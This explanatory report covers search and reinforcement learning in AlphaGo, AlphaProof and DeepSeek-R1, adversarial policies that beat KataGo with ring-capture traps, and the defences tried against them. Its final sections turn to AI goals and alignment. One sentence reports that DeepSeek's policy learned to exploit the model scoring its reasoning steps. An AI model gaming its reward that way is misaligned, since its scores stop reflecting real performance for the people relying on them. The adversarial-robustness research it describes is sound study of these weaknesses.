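Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, it gets +3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The mean serves the same purpose as the baseline in REINFORCE.

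Training then adjusts the policy to increase

J = average of min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · KL

Here ρ is the probability of an attempt under the updated policy, divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Raising J makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable. The clip function limits ρ to a range around 1, so making one lucky attempt more probable than that range allows in a single round does not raise J further. The last term penalises the policy for moving away from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

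Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions, with 16 attempts at each. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its attempts also grew much longer, and in more of them it checked earlier steps or tried a second approach. But its working was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the second model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added examples of readable reasoning, as well as training on general tasks. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the same competition.

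### A model-free method that can learn to explore

GRPO learns only from attempts the model has made and the rewards they earned, without predicting what an action will lead to. It resembles the self-play stage of the original AlphaGo's training, which used REINFORCE.

The "environment", however, is trivially easy to model. The state is the text so far, an action adds a token, and the next state is the old text with that token added. A program could therefore return to the middle of an attempt and try another continuation. Moerland and colleagues count this kind of reversible access as having a model. GRPO restarts only from the question. It also has no estimate of how promising a half-finished attempt is, so it cannot use the predictable next states to plan.

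A policy trained this way may still explore. In one example from DeepSeek-AI, an intermediate version of R1-Zero had to solve an equation with nested square roots. It squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, wrote that it should re-evaluate, and went back to the original equation. Model-free training had also produced planning in the *Sokoban* agent, but that planning took place in the network's activations.

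GRPO can reinforce backtracking because an attempt that recovers from a mistake gets the same reward as one that avoids it. But every token in a successful attempt also gets the same advantage, including those in the abandoned detour. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode with Eric Jang contrasts this with tree search, and treats noisy updates and the difficulty of assigning credit to particular steps as central problems for model-free training. AlphaGo Zero's search supplied a separate target for every position. DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem in a set of 2024 competitions, and in training an attempt of that length gets a single right-or-wrong score.

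### How a chain of reasoning differs from a search tree

The parts of AlphaZero's search have only loose counterparts in written reasoning:

| Part | AlphaZero's search | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| State | A board position | The question and all the text so far |
| Move | A legal move | The next token or, more loosely, the next step of the argument |
| Prior | The policy network's probability for the move | The language model's probability for the token |
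| Evaluation | A number from the value network | A written check or remark, if the model writes one |
| Backup | A program averages results along the path | No fixed procedure; later text can take earlier results into account |
| Final choice | The most visited move | The answer at the end |

When AlphaZero abandons a line, its next simulation starts from an exact copy of the root position. A language model that abandons a line of reasoning still has the failed attempt in its text. This can help, because the reason one approach failed may rule out others, but an early error can also influence everything the model writes afterwards.

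AlphaZero's search eventually tries moves it has neglected, but nothing forces a language model to try an alternative as it writes out its reasoning. DeepSeek-AI reports that its R1 model sometimes gets stuck on wrong paths. R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the AIME problems in a single attempt, and 90.0 per cent when it made 64 attempts at each problem and only one had to be correct.

R1 adjusts how much it writes, using fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. This is a kind of control over search effort, which the model learned without a programmer specifying when to stop.

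### Why tree search failed at DeepSeek

DeepSeek had tried to follow AlphaGo and AlphaZero more closely. In an early experiment, its researchers prompted a model to divide its answers into marked reasoning steps, so that a Monte Carlo tree search could treat each step as a move. A previously trained value model guided the search. The researchers then trained both the policy and the value model on the questions and the answers the search found, and repeated the process.

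Search improved the answers when it used the value model trained beforehand, but the repeated training did not produce the steady improvement that AlphaZero had shown. DeepSeek-AI gives two reasons. First, text has far more possible continuations than Go. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, for example, there are 10¹⁵ sequences of three tokens, compared with about 16 million sequences of three moves in Go. The researchers limited how many continuations the search could add at each point, but the search could then settle on a mediocre approach and miss better ones. Second, the value model guides every step of the search, and the researchers found it hard to train one that could judge a partial argument accurately.

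The value model seems the more serious problem. Go also has far too many sequences to search, but AlphaGo's value network could estimate who was winning, whereas there is no agreed way to score a half-finished argument in prose. DeepSeek had a related problem when it tried rewarding individual reasoning steps. It was hard to define a step or judge whether it was correct, and the policy learned to exploit the model that scored them.

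DeepSeek-AI gives no scores for the search experiment and says its failure doesn't show that the approach cannot work. Others have returned to the approach. *DeepSearch* (2025), for example, proposes using Monte Carlo tree search to overcome a bottleneck in training on checked answers.

### AlphaProof's exact rules

Tree search did work for mathematics when a program could check each step. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language with a checker that confirms whether a finished proof is valid. It builds each proof by applying "tactics", small programs that change what remains to be proved. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the list of known facts and remaining goals, an action is a tactic, and every tactic earns a reward of −1, which favours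 short proofs. Lean computes exactly what each tactic does, and AlphaProof can save a state and return to it, so Lean plays the same role in the search as the rules of Go.

A language model with 3 billion parameters reads the state, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. The search differs from AlphaZero's because a tactic may split a goal in two. To prove "P and Q", the program has to prove both parts, but it needs only one working tactic for each goal. A split goal takes the value of its longest branch. If P needs three more tactics and Q needs five, the value is −5. If each needs four, the value is −4, although the total work is the same. This encourages the program to split problems evenly.

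AlphaProof's training began with 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, followed by about 300,000 examples of tactics from human proofs. The main stage needed many more problems, because theorem proving has no single starting point like the opening position in Go, from which self-play can reach every other position. A version of Google's Gemini language model translated about a million written problems into some 80 million formal statements. Many translations changed the problem's meaning, but AlphaProof could still learn by trying to prove or disprove them. Like AlphaGo Zero, it trained its network on what its search found. The final network solved about 30 per cent of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations, a level that earlier versions could not reach even with far more search.

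For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues training after it is given the problem. It generates variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and runs the same training loop on them. Hubert and colleagues measured the percentage of problems AlphaProof solved in three sets that they had kept out of training. The computation figures are averages per problem on Google's TPU chips.

| Method and computation | School competitions (miniF2F) | Past International Olympiads | Putnam university competition |
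|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Extra training, 50 TPU-days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Extra training, 500 TPU-days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Searching 360 times as much raised the share of Olympiad problems AlphaProof solved by about 10 percentage points. Extra training added almost 15 more points, but took a thousand times as much computation as the longer search. With the largest computing budget, AlphaProof solved over 70 per cent of the problems in algebra and number theory but only 20 per cent in combinatorics.

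At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, much longer than contestants get. Some problems required finding an answer and then proving it. For these, Gemini proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

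AlphaProof's success suggests that the number of possible continuations does not by itself explain DeepSeek's failure. A tactic is a string of text, so AlphaProof's choices are also practically unlimited. AlphaProof sampled a limited number of tactics and added more along important paths. It also had Lean to check each step, while DeepSeek had no such checker. Lean also provides reliable training data for the value estimate, because a finished proof shows how many steps were left at every point. The comparison is only suggestive, because AlphaProof's main training stage alone took about 80,000 TPU-days and the two projects differed in many other ways.

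### Search around the model or inside its text

Board games let researchers try both kinds of search with the same language model. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer trained on written records of chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled starting position), Connect Four and Hex. Given a position and a move, the model writes out the new position, lists the legal moves and estimates each one's chance of winning. It learned the estimates from strong game programs, including Stockfish for chess.

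In external search, an ordinary program runs a Monte Carlo tree search and calls the language model for priors, values and, except in Hex, the positions that moves lead to. As in MuZero, the model of the game is learned, but its states are written board positions instead of unlabelled numbers, so a person can read every node and spot an impossible one. About 99.6 per cent of the language model's updated chess positions were correct, even when the starting boards were random arrangements that never occur in play. If the output for a node breaks the required format, the search discards the node.

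In chess, more external search steadily improved the language model's play:

| Player | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|
| Language model without search | 2,923 |
| With 100 simulations | 2,988 |
| With 500 simulations | 3,131 |
| With 2,000 simulations | 3,209 |
| Stockfish at full strength | 3,474 |

These ratings are on a scale for fast games, but the language model with search was too slow to play at that speed. Search also helped in the other games, and 100 simulations added 244 points in Connect Four.

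In internal search, the language model writes out the whole search as text. Schultz and colleagues converted search trees into text and trained the model to continue it, including the step that carries values from the ends of the lines back to the current position. In one chess example, the model first preferred a move to d6. After extending its three best lines by one step, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. The model produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6 per cent of the time, and it played better when it could write a larger tree.

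Written reasoning can therefore include a proper evaluation and backup if training supplies examples of them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero received no such examples and learned its own way of using the text, which is less orderly but applies to problems that nobody knows how to set out as a tree. The experiment does not settle which kind of search is better. The internal version was not in the main tournament, and because it sometimes failed to finish games, Schultz and colleagues stopped its games once one side had a decisive advantage. Both versions also relied on game programs for training values, and the researchers consider it an open question how to obtain good values for general conversation.

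### Parallel attempts and proof checking

A simpler way to search is to have a language model make many separate attempts. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, 64 independent attempts have a 47 per cent chance of including a solution, but the system still needs a way to identify it. Taking the most common answer from R1's attempts raised its AIME score from 79.8 to 86.7 per cent, while a perfect checker choosing among 64 attempts would have reached 90.0. More attempts help only if the model sometimes finds the answer. With 64 attempts, the same method raised the score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of reasoning training, only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent.

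A proof checker can verify a formal proof almost perfectly, but it cannot verify that the formal statement captures the original question. It also does not show how a program found the proof, because a tree search, one long chain of reasoning and thousands of parallel attempts could all produce the same Lean file. To tell these methods apart, outsiders need to know what the laboratory ran, how many attempts it made and how it selected the result.

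Hubert and colleagues disclosed most of this for AlphaProof, but less is clear about what followed. In a November 2025 discussion hosted by the Lean community (2025), a participant who understood that DeepMind had entered that year's Olympiad with Gemini directly, without using Lean as a checker, asked whether AlphaProof's approach was inferior to a general model. The change alone does not show this, since a laboratory may prefer a general model because it needs no translation into Lean. Coordination between agents has also become a separate research direction. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists it among four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, alongside larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, and AI that improves itself.

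### Learning from experience or from human text

David Silver, who led AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who devised Dyna, want to take the methods behind AlphaZero and AlphaProof much further. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people cannot produce discoveries that people have not made, and that useful human data is running out. They point out that an agent trained on the best human reasoning of a thousand years ago would have inherited that era's errors about physics, and could have corrected them only by making predictions and testing them against the world.

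They propose agents that learn continuously over months or years, act through computers and instruments as well as conversation, and receive rewards based on the measured consequences of their actions. The agents would also plan with a world model. A health assistant, for example, might predict how recommending a gym or a podcast would change a user's sleep and heart rate, compare the two predictions, and correct its model when the real data arrived. Users would help decide which measurements count as reward. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has criticised this proposal, which a later section examines.

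The world model is the hardest part of this plan to judge from past successes. AlphaZero and AlphaProof had exact rules, and MuZero's learned model became unreliable for actions its policy rarely took. A health assistant would have to predict people, using slower and noisier data than a video game provides. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that real experience takes time, and suggest this could usefully slow AI's self-improvement.

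Silver and Sutton also doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for thought. A small result from DeepSeek supports this view. When the company rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, the reasoning became easier for people to read, but performance fell slightly. Silver and Sutton accept that moving away from human ways of thinking may make systems harder to interpret.

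Silver left DeepMind to pursue this programme at a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, as Fortune (2026) first reported in January. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, and by September it had hired six "cofounders", four of them from DeepMind, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026). Google Cloud supplies its computing infrastructure, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its investors Huang and Lin say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it will not use pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from human text. This goes further than AlphaProof, which started with 300 billion tokens of text and code and practised on problems written by people.

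Many researchers at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI think language models can still improve a lot, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. DeepSeek's experiments partly support this view. Reinforcement learning on checked answers worked well only in its larger models. Its smaller early models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, did not improve meaningfully and repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0 per cent on the AIME after reinforcement learning, but 72.6 per cent when trained instead to imitate reasoning written by R1. DeepSeek-AI concludes that going beyond human intelligence may take both stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

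Reasoning models already learn from their own attempts, so the argument against pure imitation does not apply to them. People still disagree about the narrower question of whether human text is a useful starting point or a lasting constraint. AlphaGo Zero showed that a program could do better without human games, but even a program that plays Go at random finishes every game and learns who won. In mathematics or medicine, a program that started without human text would rarely do anything that earns a reward, and training on that text is the easiest known way to get past that stage.

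## Does search correct the networks' mistakes?

Lean rejects any invalid step in AlphaProof's proofs, but a Go program gets an exact result only when the game ends. Until then, its search has to check the networks' judgements against further judgements by the same networks. This often works, as when Leela's search strongly favoured the winning moves that its policy network had dropped. Yet KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, lost most of its games against an opponent that beginners can beat, even when it searched with 10 million visits per move.

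### When a search can repair an error

The policy network may assign a high probability to a move that lets the opponent capture a large group of stones. If the value network correctly evaluates the position after the capture as lost, the search will correct the error. Its simulations concentrate on the capture, and the average value of the original move falls until another move overtakes it. Search can also correct the value network's errors if it gets past the misjudged positions to ones the network evaluates correctly, or to the end of the game, where the rules determine the result.

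The correction fails if the policy network gives the opponent's best reply too low a prior. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) explain that KataGo gives an untried move a provisional value somewhat below the average for the position. Suppose the best reply's provisional value is 0.2 below the value of the obvious reply, which has a prior of 0.5, and the selection formula's constant is 1. The search first tries the best reply after about 500 visits to that position if its prior is 0.01, but only after about 4 million if its prior is 0.0001. Positions several moves into the tree receive only a small share of all visits, so the search may never try a reply with the lower prior there.

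Search also fails to correct the mistake if the value network misjudges every position that the search reaches. The opponent's winning sequence then looks no better than the alternatives until its last move, so the search has nothing to guide it there. Longer sequences are harder to find because the number of possibilities grows so quickly. If five moves look plausible at each turn, there are 125 sequences of three moves but about 390,000 of eight. A search that takes the best of many estimates also tends to pick overestimates, and an opponent can make this much worse by steering the game towards positions that the network overestimates.

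### Lee Sedol's move 78

Search did not prevent AlphaGo from making a serious mistake in the fourth game of its match against Lee Sedol, the only one it lost. According to Google's account, AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game, until Lee played move 78, a wedge between AlphaGo's stones in the centre. AlphaGo replied with a mistake at move 79 and went on to lose. 9to5Google reports that Hassabis said AlphaGo detected the mistake only around move 87.

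AlphaGo probably had a good answer to move 78. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who commentated on the match, reviewed the game and concluded that the move did not work, as Garlock (2016) reports in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page puts the chance of move 78 being played at 1 in 10,000, the same figure as for move 37. A contributor to the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016) suggests that this was the policy network's prior, in which case few simulations had examined the move before Lee played it. A low prior could explain why AlphaGo was unprepared for the move, but not why it answered badly, because once Lee had played move 78, every simulation started from the position after it.

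Aja Huang, a DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaGo, discussed the mistake in a June 2016 talk, according to notes in a forum thread started by wineandgolover (2016), *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*. Huang suggested that the answer might have been too deep in the tree, or that the value network might have been weak because its training set contained too few similar positions. These explanations overlap, because depth matters only if the value network misjudges the positions along the way. AlphaGo's evaluation stayed wrong for about eight moves of actual play, which suggests that the network did misjudge them. The rollouts offered a separate check, but their moves were weak, so they would rarely have found a precise sequence.

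A newer version of AlphaGo played the position correctly, apparently because DeepMind had trained it for longer. That fixed one known mistake, but DeepMind's team had already seen AlphaGo misjudge positions for tens of moves at a stretch in about one game in five. According to beSUCCESS, Silver told reporters after the loss that it was hard to say where self-play would leave gaps in the program's knowledge, and hard to find them through internal evaluations alone.

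### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues found a systematic way to look for such holes. They trained a program, which they call an adversary, for the sole purpose of beating KataGo. Their method adapts AlphaZero's training loop:

1. The adversary starts with random weights and plays against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learns only from its own moves in these games, because imitating KataGo's moves would not help it to exploit them.
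2. When the adversary searches, it chooses its own moves with the usual selection formula but takes KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy network. It therefore looks for moves that work against KataGo, even if a better player would refute them.
3. Once the adversary wins often enough, it faces a later version of KataGo, or one that searches more.

The adversary can run KataGo's network on any position, but it cannot access the weights. During a game, it can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

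The first adversary beat KataGo playing without search in 99.9 per cent of games by getting it to end the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. The adversary secured one corner and left scattered stones in the area that KataGo seemed to control. Under the computer rules in use, KataGo could not count that area as its own until it had removed the stones. It passed anyway, the adversary passed too, and KataGo lost. After KataGo's last move, the network still put its chance of winning above 99.5 per cent and predicted an average lead of about 135 points, but KataGo lost by an average of 86.

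A little search corrected this error, even though the value estimate was almost as wrong as it could be. Searching one move past KataGo's own pass was enough to reach the end of the game and the exact score. Even when the adversary modelled KataGo's search accurately, the adversary's win rate fell from 88 per cent at 8 visits to 8 per cent at 16, and the attack no longer worked at 32.

Wang and colleagues then modified KataGo so that it could not pass while passing could still change the result. The first adversary lost every game against this version, so the researchers trained a second one against it, using about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

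### Circular groups of stones

The second adversary wins by leading KataGo to build a group of stones that forms a closed ring, and then capturing it. In one typical game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90 per cent before move 10. At move 20, the adversary started a small group that any normal player would consider lost. KataGo surrounded it, joining its own stones into a ring. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its stones with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find. It played elsewhere and lost the whole group.

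KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of such a game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The ring seems to cause the error. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by a stone or two, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. The difference hardly affected the score and did not change the best next moves or the safety of any group, but many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two positions very differently.

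The adversary, which used 600 visits per move itself, achieved these results:

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Defended | No search | 100% of 1,048 |
| Defended | 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 |
| Undefended | 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| Undefended | 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| Undefended | 10 million | 72% of 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, it needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last row covers only 50 games, so the true win rate could be from just under 60 to just over 80 per cent.

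Other superhuman Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked bot on the KGS server. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

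### Why weak players beat the adversary

The adversary plays Go badly. A novice among the researchers beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. When Wang and colleagues let the public play it on KGS, it played more than 2,300 games and was ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its strategy gives away much of the board early and works only if the opponent fails to defend the ring, so a beginner who sees the threat can defend and keep the lead. The adversary's search also predicts that its opponent will reply as KataGo would, so it is unprepared for a person who plays differently. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would help it much.

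KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat beginners, beginners beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because they give each player a single number. AlphaGo Zero's rating therefore measures how well it did against the programs in its tournament, and does not guarantee similar results against an opponent trained to exploit it.

### How much more search helped

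Increasing KataGo's search about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to 10 million visits, lowered the adversary's win rate from 97 to 72 per cent. The adversary predicts KataGo's replies from the policy network alone, and these predictions become less accurate as KataGo searches more, so part of the drop may not be due to better judgement by KataGo.

Wang and colleagues tested KataGo's judgement on ten games it had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. In each game, an expert found the last position from which KataGo could still have won. With the 1,600 visits it had used in the games, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions. With 50,000 visits it chose a winning move in five, and with 500,000 in eight. More search therefore corrected most of these errors, and this much search is practical for a single important move.

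Further training taught the adversary to set deeper traps. In games it won against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 in games against KataGo with much less search. If five moves look plausible at each turn, two extra moves multiply the number of sequences by 25. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits and gave it 1 billion visits, but it still chose a losing move in all five.

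The trap's depth is not the only difficulty, since in one position KataGo needed more than 1 million visits to avoid a capture just three moves away. Low priors can't explain much of the failure at the first move, because a search of a billion visits will have tried almost every legal move in the current position. More likely, the moves that would have saved the ring gained no advantage because the value network rated the alternatives just as highly. Low priors may still have kept the search from finding some of the adversary's later moves.

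KataGo was also more vulnerable at high search than the win rates suggest. The adversary lost nine of the 50 games against KataGo at 1 million visits, but in five of them it had reached a winning position and then let the ring escape. When Wang and colleagues had the adversary simulate KataGo's search as well as its policy network, it found the winning move in all five. In one case it had to simulate 100,000 visits for each of KataGo's replies. Winning those five games would have raised its win rate from 82 to 92 per cent.

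### Three attempted defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training it against the trap in December 2022, with about 0.08 per cent of its self-play games starting from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

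In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested a later result of Wu's training and two defences of their own. They trained new adversaries against each, with the following results when the defended program used 65,536 visits per move:

| Defence | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|
| KataGo's May 2024 network, trained on positions with rings | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against adversaries | 42% |
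| Transformer network | 78% |

Wu had kept adding positions to the training, including some from Tseng and colleagues' attacks. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network used larger, elongated rings. Another adversary had beaten the December 2023 network without a ring. It led KataGo to give away two stones where the rule against repeating an earlier board position prevented it from taking a stone back. This adversary won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but did much worse against more search, so the error resembles the early pass more than the ring.

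For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to win again. KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. With at least 16 visits per move, each new version could usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. But the final adversary, which had used about a quarter as much computation as the network it attacked, still won 42 per cent of its games. Its rings typically enclosed a very small group, which to a human player is a minor variation and no harder to defend against.

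This training still gave real protection. Tseng and colleagues trained a separate adversary against the final network, using less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train that network. It won 81 per cent of games when the network searched with 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits. The original adversary's success against KataGo at low search had carried over to high search much more easily.

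The third defence tested whether the design of the network was to blame. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which might fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, until it played at about the level of the best professionals with 32,768 visits. An adversary given some further training beat it in 78 per cent of games. Even the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 per cent of games when the transformer used 512 visits. The 78 per cent does not mean that transformers are more vulnerable, because this one was weaker than KataGo and had trained far less.

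### Why the weakness persists

The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks alone cause the problem, although Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it. They think self-play is a more likely cause. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots. If neither side recognises that a ring is in danger, neither will try to capture one, and the game results will not correct the value network. The policy's training targets come from a search that uses the same value network, so they can contain the same mistake. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but programs such as KataGo only approximate them.

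Self-play explains how the error could survive, but not why it is so hard to remove. During the nine rounds of training, KataGo played many games against an adversary that attacked its rings. It learned to defend against the variations it had met, but a slightly different one defeated it again. People grasp the general idea quickly and can teach it to a novice. The way these networks generalise must therefore be part of the problem, but neither group of researchers has identified the mechanism. Wang and colleagues found one clue in the 26th layer of KataGo's network, where a few channels responded very differently to complete and broken rings. Wu's training on rings changed the same channels.

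Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one adversary took little computation, but finding new ones took a lot. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. They suggest that a large and varied enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, so ways of finding attacks with less computation would help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which a program fails. It does not require training an adversary or depend on how the program is built. Finding failures quickly would avoid the heaviest computation that Tseng and colleagues identified, though a network would still have to learn something general from those failures.

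They also suggest training a program against a population of different opponents, which would be less likely to share its blind spots. Another proposal is to let the program keep learning while in use. Every adversary described here could practise against a fixed opponent for as long as its makers liked.

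## Where do such a system's goals sit, and can they be changed?

KataGo's training rewarded it for winning, yet against the adversary its search kept choosing moves that lost, because its value network rated the resulting positions as won. Knowing the reward is therefore not enough to know what a finished system will pursue. In AlphaGo, the goal of winning enters in four places:

| Place | How the goal enters | Effect of reversing it alone in the finished program |
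|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | It decides who won a rollout | Rollout results change sign |
| Training reward | Wins and losses shaped the self-play policy and the value network | None, until the networks train again |
| Value network | It stores a learned estimate of who will win | The network's half of each evaluation changes sign |
| Prior | It imitates people who were trying to win | The search starts with different moves |

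The prior differs from the rest of the system because it was trained without reward. If AlphaGo's reward had been zero throughout, its prior would still have suggested sensible moves. A program that starts from random weights has no source of sensible moves besides reward. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes notes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that MuZero with a reward of zero would produce random outputs forever.

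### Telling AlphaGo to lose

In the worked example of AlphaGo's search, a position with a value estimate of 0.4 and a won rollout scored 0.7, the average of 0.4 and 1. Suppose the programmers now want AlphaGo to lose, so they reverse the scoring rule to make the player with less of the board the winner. The new rule changes only the rollout, which now counts as −1. The value network still outputs 0.4, so the position scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.3, when it should score −0.7.

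That score has the right sign only because a single rollout gives a more extreme result than the network does. Over 100 rollouts from this position, AlphaGo might win 70, for an average of 0.4, which agrees with the network. The reversed rule turns that average into −0.4, which cancels the network's 0.4 and leaves a score of 0. The score is also 0 in a position that AlphaGo is losing badly. Wherever the network and the rollouts agree, the score gives the search no basis for choosing one move over another.

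When every move has a mean value of 0, the selection formula distributes visits in proportion to the priors, so AlphaGo plays the move its policy network gives the highest probability. That is the move a strong human player would be most likely to choose when trying to win. The order to lose would therefore have made AlphaGo play much like its policy network alone. It would have been far weaker but still playing to win.

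Reversing the value network's output as well brings the score to −0.7. The search can then quickly overcome the prior near the root. Suppose a move that is good for losing has a prior of 0.001, its only serious rival is a winning move with a prior of 0.5, and c = 5. While the evaluations cancel, the search first tries the losing move after about 500 visits. Once the winning move averages −0.4, the search tries the losing move after about 33. Most positions deeper in the tree get fewer than 33 visits, so the search there still has both players making ordinary winning moves.

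Even −0.7 would be a poor forecast, because the value network predicts who wins when the self-play policy plays both sides, and the rollout policy imitates people. Both therefore describe games in which each side is trying to win. In a contest to lose, a player who is far ahead can fill in territory or give stones away. The networks could learn how such games go only from new self-play with the reward reversed. For AlphaGo Zero, which learned nothing from human games, this would mean repeating the three days of training. MuZero would also need retraining to forecast accurately. Because it searches among learned hidden states, its search contains no scoring rule to edit.

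### Writing the goal down

The easiest part of AlphaGo's goal to change was the rule a programmer wrote. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wants future AI systems to have explicit goals of this kind. In LeCun's (2026) "objective-driven" design, a world model predicts the results of possible actions, and the system searches for the sequence of actions that best meets a task objective, subject to guardrail objectives that express safety constraints. LeCun (2023) applies the guardrails to the whole predicted sequence of states and lists Monte Carlo tree search among the possible planning methods. A separate module sets the costs for each new task, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*. LeCun (2024) wants such systems to be controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning".

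Suppose a robot has to carry a hot drink across a kitchen, with a task cost of 1 per second. The short route takes 6 seconds but passes close to a child, which adds a guardrail cost of 100. The long route takes 9 seconds and passes nobody. The totals are 106 and 9, so the robot takes the long route. To make it move quietly instead of quickly, an engineer would replace the task cost, without retraining a policy. The engineer could also read the predicted route and its costs before the robot moved.

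The guardrail works only if the model predicts the danger. If the child is standing clear of the short route and the model doesn't predict a step forward, that route has a penalty of 6 and the robot takes it. LeCun proposes handling uncertainty by planning for several possible futures, which helps here only if they include the child stepping forward. If that happens in one of ten futures, the short route's penalty is 16 on average and 106 at worst, so the robot avoids it whether it plans for the average or the worst case.

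Existing learned models give some reason for concern. A value-equivalent model need not distinguish situations that differ only in something the reward ignores, such as where the child is standing. LeCun's world models would learn from what the system senses, which should reduce this problem. MuZero's models were least accurate for actions that their agents rarely took, and an inventive plan consists largely of such actions. A planner that compares many plans will tend to pick ones whose guardrail costs the model has underestimated. LeCun's full design also includes a trained critic that estimates costs further ahead, so part of the goal would still be learned.

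*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) calls for stronger checks, with a formal safety specification and a verifier that certifies that the system meets it according to the world model. Lean serves as the verifier for AlphaProof, but a safety specification can fail to capture what people meant, just as a formal statement can misstate the original problem. Engineers have yet to build either proposed system for the open world.

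### When the learned value departs from the reward

Byrnes agrees that powerful future AI may well plan with a learned model and learn from rewards. According to Asterisk, this picture overlaps substantially with LeCun's. But Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to give such a system safe goals, and argues this in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a reply to Silver and Sutton.

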